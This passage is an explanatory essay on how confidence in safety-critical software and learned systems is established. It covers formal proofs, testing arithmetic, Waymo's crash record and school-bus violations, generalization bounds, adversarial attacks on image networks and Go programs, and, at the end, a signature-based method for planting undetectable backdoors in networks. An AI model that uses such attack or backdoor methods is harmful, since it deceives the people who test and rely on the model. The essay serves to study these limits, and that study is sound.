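Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened inside code that a tool had generated from the verified program. A server ran out of a kind of working memory that the proof had not taken into account while trying to update another server that had missed more than 500,000 requests. The errors in the tools were outside the parts that do the logical reasoning, but the build tool's error was still serious because the tool would have accepted a program that asserted something plainly false.

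Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems, so finding none is good evidence for verification. In 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They rightly decline to compare the totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with few features, while the others were large products with many users reporting faults. In a mailing-list post about the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. Neither the study nor the post makes that comparison, so the evidence supports the claim that proofs remove errors from the parts they cover, but not that a proof is the best use of a given budget.

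Fonseca and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pattern. In unverified code, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure, while in verified code the specification or the verifier must also contain a mistake that happens to hide the programmer's.

### What the specification leaves out

A valid proof with true premises can also establish the wrong thing. *The Proof*, by the seL4 group at Trustworthy Systems, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

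Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, which could make a bank's server pay out twice. IronFleet's program discarded duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that this was not a bug, because they did not take the consistency property they had proved to include protection against duplicates, and they added a comment to the code to say so. The experts in both groups disagreed about what the specification was supposed to mean.

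The braking rule has similar gaps. Its specification requires only that the car never hit a fixed obstacle, so a car that never moves satisfies it. So does a car that brakes hard for a cardboard box on a motorway and is hit by the lorry behind. An engineer can add the lorry to the specification, but only after thinking of it. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, including the machine and the people who handle it directly but not the wider setting.

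Klein and colleagues concede that their proof only shows the program to have the same bugs as its specification. But they argue that people are more likely to notice a mistake in the specification, because it is a third of the size of the C code when written in the same notation and deals with simpler concepts. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test specifications, which damages a program at random and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably omits something. In three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicates without failing verification. This method can reveal a function missing from the specification only if the programmers included it in the code.

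### Writing down what everybody knows

The braking rule needs five premises. A program that had to derive everything a careful driver knows would need far more, including that a child may follow a ball into the street. From the 1970s on, builders of expert systems tried to write down specialist knowledge as rules, and their experience shows how much knowledge can be captured this way.

MYCIN, a Stanford University program that never went into routine clinical use, used several hundred rules to identify bacteria and choose antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists rated its treatments for ten meningitis patients alongside those of human doctors, without knowing which were which. They judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65 percent of ratings, and those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty in 42.5 to 62.5 percent. So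 hand-written rules could match experts on a narrow task. But most of MYCIN's rules recorded a judgement about how strongly some evidence supported a conclusion, and a chain of such judgements doesn't prove the final conclusion.

In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON to check that customers' orders contained all the parts they needed. XCON's rules grew into the thousands, and the company's engineers had to keep revising them because the products kept changing. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a far more ambitious project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Its staff entered millions of statements over the following decades, but the result still fell well short of ordinary common sense.

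Platzer says that researchers at first considerably underestimated this problem. One reason is exceptions like Tweety the penguin. Nonmonotonic logics handle such exceptions by letting a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns of one. That is closer to how people reason, but a conclusion that new facts can overturn is a poor basis for a guarantee. Platzer adds that reasoning over a huge collection of facts is slow unless the collection has a useful structure.

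### The cost of finding a proof

Checking a proof is quick compared with finding one. The inference about rain and wet roads had two statements, so there were four combinations of true and false to check. With 50 statements there are about 10¹⁵, and a computer that tried a billion a second would take 13 days. With 100 statements it would take about 40 trillion years. Real provers avoid most of this work and routinely solve very large problems, but no known method is fast on all of them. Richer logics are harder still, and for some of them no general procedure can answer every question.

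People therefore guide the search, and their time is expensive. Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing seL4 and about 20 on the proof, which ran to 200,000 lines. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that others can reuse, and they estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take 6. In their 2014 paper they put the total cost at $362 per line of code. The rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security grade, which requires less proof. The proof was cheap by that standard, but most software never goes through such certification.

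Changes to the program also require more verification work. Small optimisations that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify, and a large one took five months. Verifying the large one exposed a few rare errors, and correcting them made the kernel slightly slower. By 2014 the developers had a still faster version that they had not verified, so users had to choose between the fastest code and the proved code. Verification work can be useful even before a proof exists. Platzer mentions a project that found bugs in Java's standard library and then proved the corrected code right.

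### A proof about a program and a proof about the world

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs long before seL4. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, and that many published proofs fail along the way. A proof that a program is correct is long and dull, so nobody will do any of this for it. De Millo and colleagues concluded that program proofs could not earn the kind of confidence that mathematical ones do.

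De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read proofs of programs. The seL4 proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high if printed. But a machine can check every line, and Klein and colleagues note that their theorem prover can export its proofs to a small, independent checker. That checker is short enough for people to read, and they use it on many different proofs, so it does go through something like the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. Their objection still applies to specifications, as the disagreement over IronFleet shows. No checker can confirm that a specification expresses what people want, so people still have to read it and argue about it.

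Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine that obeys stated rules, but deduction cannot establish whether a physical computer obeys those rules. That is an empirical question, so a proof about a program cannot by itself prove what will happen when someone runs it.

Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that Fetzer was attacking a parody of their field, since nobody in it believed that a proof could guarantee how hardware behaves. Practitioners generally state their assumptions. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute". But they also write that they can predict exactly how the kernel will behave "in every possible situation", and a reader who skipped the list of assumptions could easily have thought those situations included running on a processor that leaks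 secrets. So Fetzer's warning was of some use, even if the experts already knew it.

Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies to every use of mathematics in engineering. A calculation that a bridge will hold also describes an idealised bridge, so engineers test the steel as well. A conditional guarantee is useful because engineers can check its premises one by one instead of having to judge the whole machine at once. If the braking rule is proved, the car can hit a fixed obstacle only when at least one premise is false. Suppose that the road is too slippery in one emergency stop in 1,000, that the brakes respond late in one in 10,000, and that the other premises always hold. Then the car hits the obstacle in at most 11 of every 10,000 emergency stops, whether or not the two problems tend to occur together.

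That bound is only as good as the two estimates, which have to come from measuring roads and brakes. It is also far higher than one failure in a billion. To lower it, the engineers would have to improve the tyres, the brakes or the measurement of grip, because rechecking the algebra would not reduce it.

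## Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A few thousand emergency stops are enough to show that the road is too slippery in about one stop out of every 1,000. Lower rates take more trials to establish, and the strictest targets in aviation and driving would take more trials than anyone could run. This is a bigger problem for a trained network than for the braking rule, because most of what anyone knows about the network comes from tests.

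### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, engineers want to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, they rule out any p that would have given such a clean record a chance of less than 5 percent. The largest p left solves

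(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure per test is below one in 1,000. The same ratio applies to hours of operation, so a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours needs three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running at once.

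Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of about 115,000 years, or one billion hours, because they use a weaker criterion. They say that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours are about even. One derivation treats every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving t more hours is then n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n. By the 95 percent convention, a billion hours without failure would show only that the failure rate is below three in a billion per hour.

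Even these figures hold only if, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, engineers pick the tests at random from the situations the system will meet, in the right proportions, and judge every result correctly. Bounding the error rate at one in a billion images would take three billion correctly labelled images that represent real roads. Obtaining those images is harder than running the network on them, because a computer can process millions of stored images a day. A simulator can easily produce labelled scenes, but the bound then applies only to the simulated roads.

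Systems that rarely receive input can be an exception. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet a target as strict as aviation's. For flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, they calculate that testing would take more than a million years.

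### Removing bugs and adding backups

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways in which engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from the improvement that comes with fixing bugs. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to these data implies that each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the failure probability for a ten-hour flight down to 10⁻⁹.

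Programmers can repair a bug only after it appears, and the better the program gets, the longer the next bug takes to appear. Butler and Finelli calculate that the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years of running to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues beyond the data, which stop at about one failure in 1,300 inputs, while the target is about three in 10¹⁵.

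People also hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, and a new input arrives every second. If the errors are independent, at least two versions fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, so the system fails about once in 93 million hours. If the versions always fail on the same inputs, the system fails about once in 280 hours, as often as a single version would.

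Real versions fall in between. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict, and other experimenters confirmed this. In more reliable systems, coincident errors may be too rare to observe but still frequent enough to make the system unsafe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably include no coincident failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

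The same problem arises when engineers use several neural networks as backups for one another. Three networks trained on Platzer's photographs, in which it rained only at night, could all learn to detect darkness instead of rain. They would then all classify a road in a daytime storm as dry. Backups that use different training data or a different type of sensor are more likely to make different errors, and they can make a car much safer. But engineers can't test them for long enough to show that they fail together as rarely as once in a billion hours.

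Butler and Finelli's argument applies to software in general, including hand-written code. If testing were the only source of evidence, a conventional flight-control program would be no easier to justify than a neural network.

### What confidence in the design adds

Aircraft makers also examine how the software was designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this evidence with testing using conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the examination leaves engineers 95 percent confident that a program has no faults, and the program then runs for n hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the program is likely to run for another 10n hours without failing.

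There is a 5 percent chance that the program has faults, and nobody knows how often they would cause a failure, so the method conservatively assumes the rate that gives the worst prediction. Faults that cause frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, while faults that almost never cause one hardly matter. The worst rate lies in between, at about 0.24 failures per n hours. A program with that rate has a 79 percent chance of passing the test and then a 91 percent chance of failing within the next 10n hours. The chance that the program has faults, passes and then fails is therefore at most 0.05 × 0.79 × 0.91, or about 3.6 percent. This figure barely changes after allowing for the small chance that the program fails the test, so the engineers can be about 96 percent confident in the next 10n hours. Without the prior confidence, the formula n/(n + t) would give them only 9 percent.

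Engineers also don't need to show on the first day that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole working life. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 100,000 hours might cover the few aircraft flying in the first year, which would require only 10,000 hours of testing. Each year's experience then supports the claim for the next year and a larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, has criticised this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but he accepts it when there is justified confidence from the start. He also points out that early users face a greater risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede this.

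Most of the assurance in this calculation comes from the prior confidence. Even without the test, the chance of a failure would be at most 5 percent. If the engineers were only 50 percent confident that the program had no faults, the same test would leave a worst-case risk of about 40 percent. Developers of an image classifier usually can't claim any such confidence, because they know from their own test images that it makes mistakes. To argue instead that none of those mistakes is dangerous, they would need to know why the classifier makes them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible at present, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque.

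Retraining weakens the evidence further. When programmers change a conventional program, they can often show from the code that the change cannot affect a function such as braking. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the new version may give different outputs for any input, even if its average score is higher. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. Developers can rerun their stored tests on the new version, but this doesn't replace the years of road experience gathered with the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the changes that anyone who argues from past experience has to address.

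### Driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to measure some crash rates directly. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo has the largest published record, reporting 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For comparison with human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

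The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American car insurers, made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and kept those that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates.

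| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83–99% |
| IIHS | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

The intervals are based on the approximate numbers of Waymo crashes (156, 3 and 64) and account only for chance variation in those numbers. They leave out error in the human figures, which is probably the larger uncertainty. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 73 percent. Waymo has not been able to adjust for time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night.

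*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on the types of crashes driverless cars have, summarizes two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The more recent study covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo, whose researchers carried it out, puts the reduction in intersection crashes with injuries at 96 percent.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is a weak standard, since the average includes distracted people and old cars without automatic emergency braking. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous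 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's advantage also varies between cities. In the IIHS study reported in Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), its crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. A critic of the safety argument can fairly say that a long record has justified a claim about a machine with learned components without a proof. But the record covers the whole service, including its maps and the staff who respond to queries from the cars, so it doesn't show how safely a network would drive on its own.

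The rates in the table are also far above one in a billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have about two injury crashes in 100,000 hours, and about four serious ones in ten million hours. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, which is not yet enough for Waymo to analyse fatal crashes separately. By the 3/n rule, even no fatal crashes over that distance would establish only that the rate is below 11 per billion miles, which is about the rate for American drivers. At least one person has died, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and was then hit by another car.

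To confirm a rate below one death per billion miles, the cars would have to drive three billion miles without a death. At the fleet's spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 15 years. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the target should be 10 or even 100 times stricter, given the likely public reaction to deaths, which would raise the time to 150 or 1,500 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but Waymo would have to keep the software much the same throughout for the miles to count as a test of one system. The safety argument also requires a justification before the cars go into use, but this evidence comes from exposing the public to them.

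### Stopping for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In Texas they must stay stopped until the bus moves on, its lights stop flashing, or its driver waves them through. The rule is exact, and Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly even though their average crash record was good.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles when the company released new software in August 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in the bus's way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The earlier miles had not revealed this behaviour because it only appeared with the new release.

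Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a separate incident, and judged that more were likely given the distance the fleet was covering. Waymo had corrected the software in all affected vehicles by 17 November, and formally recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

None of these violations affected the crash rates, because nobody was hit. They may also have been rare as a share of all encounters. In Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo's safety chief says the cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week. But a low average is less reassuring when every car runs the same software, because a fault can recur wherever the same situation arises. This makes the fleet's errors correlated in a way that the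 errors of thousands of human drivers are not.

The violations continued after the correction. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23, and it asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were using the buses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes one of the later cases. On 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

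Human drivers break this rule too, and in this case a human error caused the Waymo car to break it. Waymo's cars might well commit fewer violations per encounter than people do. That would support a claim that they are an improvement on human drivers, but not a claim that they always stop for school buses, which a single violation refutes.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, since most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If "thousands" of encounters means at least 2,000 a week, there would be 40,000 encounters in about 20 school weeks. By the 3/n rule, no citations over that many encounters would put the violation rate below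 about one in 13,000, provided that every violation leads to a citation and the software stayed the same.

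## Why a trained network can be wrong on new inputs

The 3/n rule applies only to tests that played no part in building the system. Developers of a neural network usually have far more training examples than test cases, and the trained network often gets nearly all the training examples right. This is weaker evidence that it will be right on new inputs, because the training program set the weights to fit those examples. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program that has learned from examples will do on new ones, lets us calculate how much weaker this evidence is.

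### What a perfect training score proves

Suppose a training program selects one function from a list H of candidates, and this function labels all n examples correctly. The examples are independent draws from some source, such as a camera on a certain road, and new inputs will come from the same source. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the source's inputs gets all n examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is itself less than e^(−εn). The list has |H| candidates, so the probability that any candidate this bad gets a perfect score by luck is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting that equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

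ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected function's error rate on new inputs is at most ε. If H contains a single function and δ is 0.05, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule. The ln|H| term therefore accounts for choosing the function after seeing the examples. If H is a list of 1,000 simple rules, ln|H| is only 6.9, so a million examples without an error would put the error rate below about one in 100,000.

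A network needs far more examples. A million weights of 16 bits each have 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is 16,000,000 × 0.693, or about 11 million. With a million examples, the bound on the error rate is about 11. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 1.1 billion examples, even though a network with a million weights is tiny by current standards.

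Counting the possible settings more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. Networks can fit images with random labels, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out. If there are ten labels, a network that has memorised random ones will be wrong on nine new images out of ten. A bound on the error rate that depends only on the network's size and its perfect training score has to hold for this network too, so it can't be below 90 percent.

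Tighter bounds use a property of the particular trained network, often how far developers can compress it. Suppose they fix a coding scheme before training, then compress the trained network from 16 million bits to 10,000, and it still gets every example right. In the formula, 10,000 × 0.693 replaces ln|H|, and the bound drops to 0.7 percent. Real networks can be compressed, though usually less than that. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first meaningful bounds for networks of practical size in this way, but called them "far from tight". A sharp bound would have required about ten times more compression.

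*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives upper bounds on a network's error rate from the quality of its internal representations. Its best bounds are 2.6 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits), 12.4 percent for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and 44.6 percent for CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories). For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the CIFAR-100 bound still doesn't rule out any error rate. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds a network's error indirectly, by bounding the error of a simpler stand-in and how often the two disagree.

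*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also gives bounds for language models with nearly a billion parameters, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives them for one with 70 billion. These bounds limit how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, which has little to do with whether the text is true.

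For safety, the size of these bounds matters more than what explains them. *Position* (2025) objects that a tight bound may reflect a good compression scheme and not the reason the network works, but a valid bound holds either way. If a digit classifier makes 30 errors on 10,000 fresh test images, developers can already put its error rate below about 0.4 percent, which is much better than a bound of 2.6 percent. So the theory does not spare them the very long tests that low failure rates require.

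### When the source changes

All of these bounds, including the 3/n rule, apply only to inputs from the same source as the examples. Platzer's rain classifier, which learned to detect darkness because its photographs showed rain only at night, illustrates this limit. Suppose its developers set aside 2,000 of the photographs for a final test, and the network gets all of them right. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on photographs from this collection is below 0.15 percent. Platzer notes that setting data aside can't reveal the problem, because the test photographs have the same flaw as the training photographs. If wet and dry roads are equally common both by day and by night where the car drives, the network will be wrong half the time.

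A little arithmetic gives the general case. Let q be the fraction of inputs in use that are of a kind the old source never produced. If the network's error rate is e₀ on familiar inputs and e₁ on new kinds, its overall error rate is

(1 − q)e₀ + qe₁

Training and testing on the old source can bring e₀, the error rate on inputs from that source, close to zero, but e₁, the error rate on new kinds of input, could still be as high as 1. If one road image in 1,000 is of a new kind, developers who know nothing else about the network can't justify claiming an overall error rate below one in 1,000, however much data they collect from the old source.

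Safety engineering has always had a version of this problem. The National Academies observe that the usual case for a machine's safety relies on it working in environments similar to those its designers considered. The proved braking rule fails on ice for the same reason, but its false premise is a single line, which engineers can check by measurement. The premise that new images come from the same source as the old ones covers the light, the weather, the camera, people's clothing and everything else in view, and nobody knows which of these the network depends on. Developers can add photographs of daytime storms once they think of them, but the gaps that nobody has thought of remain.

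### Accidental cues

Darkness is an accidental cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to that answer. Training reinforces the use of any cue that lowers the error, so a network may rely on an accidental cue when it is easier to detect than the intended one.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. A network could therefore do well by identifying which system an X-ray came from, and networks could do this almost perfectly. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both drawn from these two systems, the trained network ranked them correctly 93 percent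 of the time. Ranking by hospital system alone would have achieved 86 percent. On X-rays from a third system, the trained network's accuracy at this ranking task fell to 82 percent.

Zech and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from the hospital cue, since the third system's patients and equipment were also different. A hospital that wanted to buy the network would face the same uncertainty. If a decision tree contained the rule "from hospital A, so probably pneumonia", a doctor could read the rule and delete it. With a network, someone has to guess which cue it might be using and then collect examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer. Until someone does, the network can rely on the cue for years and still give correct answers.

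### Inputs that someone chooses

An attacker can calculate changes to an input that cause a network to make an error but leave the input looking ordinary to people. Suppose one unit in the network's first layer multiplies 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by weights and adds up the results, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the sum, but together they add 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.04.

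The calculated change is nearly 400 times as effective as random noise, although a viewer would notice neither. Tests with random noise are therefore very unlikely to uncover the weakness. Real networks have many layers, but an attacker can still find which way to change each pixel by running backpropagation on the pixels instead of the weights.

Researchers often measure resistance to such attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2024) reported a network that classified a record 74 percent of images correctly under attack, and about 94 percent of unaltered images. The paper predicted that further scaling would level off near 90 percent, which is about what people achieve, because some of the altered images no longer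 show what the label states. The 74 percent comes from a standard set of attacks, so a better attack could lower it. Only a proof can rule out every successful attack within the limit, and researchers have such proofs for some networks.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) applies similar changes to LeWorldModel, a learned planner that receives a picture of a goal, such as a block in a certain position, and works out actions to reach it. The attack alters the picture, again by at most 8 steps out of 255, to make the planner's internal description of the goal closely match its description of a different one. In four simulated tasks, the attack closed 82 to 97 percent of the squared distance between the two descriptions. The harm to planning depended on how much the task relied on the altered information.

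Adversarial inputs show that a network can be wrong on an image close to a familiar one, but they are little evidence of how often it will fail when nobody is trying to make it fail. Natural noise almost never lines up with a network's weights the way an adversarial change does, and the camera of an infusion pump or a tractor is unlikely to be attacked. Adversarial inputs matter more for machines that strangers have a reason to attack, and for software agents that read whatever other people send them.

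### Superhuman players with a weak spot

Image classifiers are not much better than people at recognising images. The board game Go offers a good test of whether a much more capable system is harder to fool, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The programs train by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent playing to win in every training game.

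*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available for download. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a conventional search program, which plays out possible continuations according to the rules. The number of positions visited per move measures how far the search goes. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

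When KataGo played without search, the first adversary learned to make it pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the protected version, learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured whole. This adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

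KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the other two alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds, and the second replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, the attack on the December 2023 network won less often when KataGo searched more positions, winning 27 percent of games at 65,536 positions.

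| Network under attack | Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with examples of newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
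| KataGo, retrained | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row gives the result for an adversary that had trained further against that network or a closely related one. All of these adversaries exploited some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

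The adversary still won most games when the Go program searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The search follows the rules of Go exactly, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network evaluates the ring of stones incorrectly. A symbolic component that takes its facts from a network can therefore pass on the network's mistakes, even if its own steps are all correct.

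People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, even after giving it a head start of nine stones. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a head start of two stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had spent months studying the program and still wasn't confident that he could win consistently on those terms. Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo, but the difference in handicap is still large. KataGo's rating measures its strength in ordinary games and did not reveal the weakness.

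Nobody has shown that the weakness can't be fixed. Defending against a known attack took few resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more of this training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. But the evidence so far favours the attacker, and not only in Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 91 to 16 percent, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak spot.

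KataGo's own training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. These are stronger than their predecessors, but Tseng and colleagues' result for a transformer is a good reason to test them for the ring weakness before assuming the switch fixed it.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

KataGo's weakness arose by accident, but a dishonest developer could also plant one on purpose. Such a planted weakness, called a backdoor, lets anyone who knows a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a buyer may have no practical way to find it.

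Their first method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a public key, but nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the secret key. The dishonest developer adds a component that reads part of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a message and its signature. The component changes the network's output if the signature is valid and leaves it alone otherwise. The key holder can turn any image into a trigger by rewriting those digits. A tester who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find a trigger, so even billions of tests would almost certainly find none.

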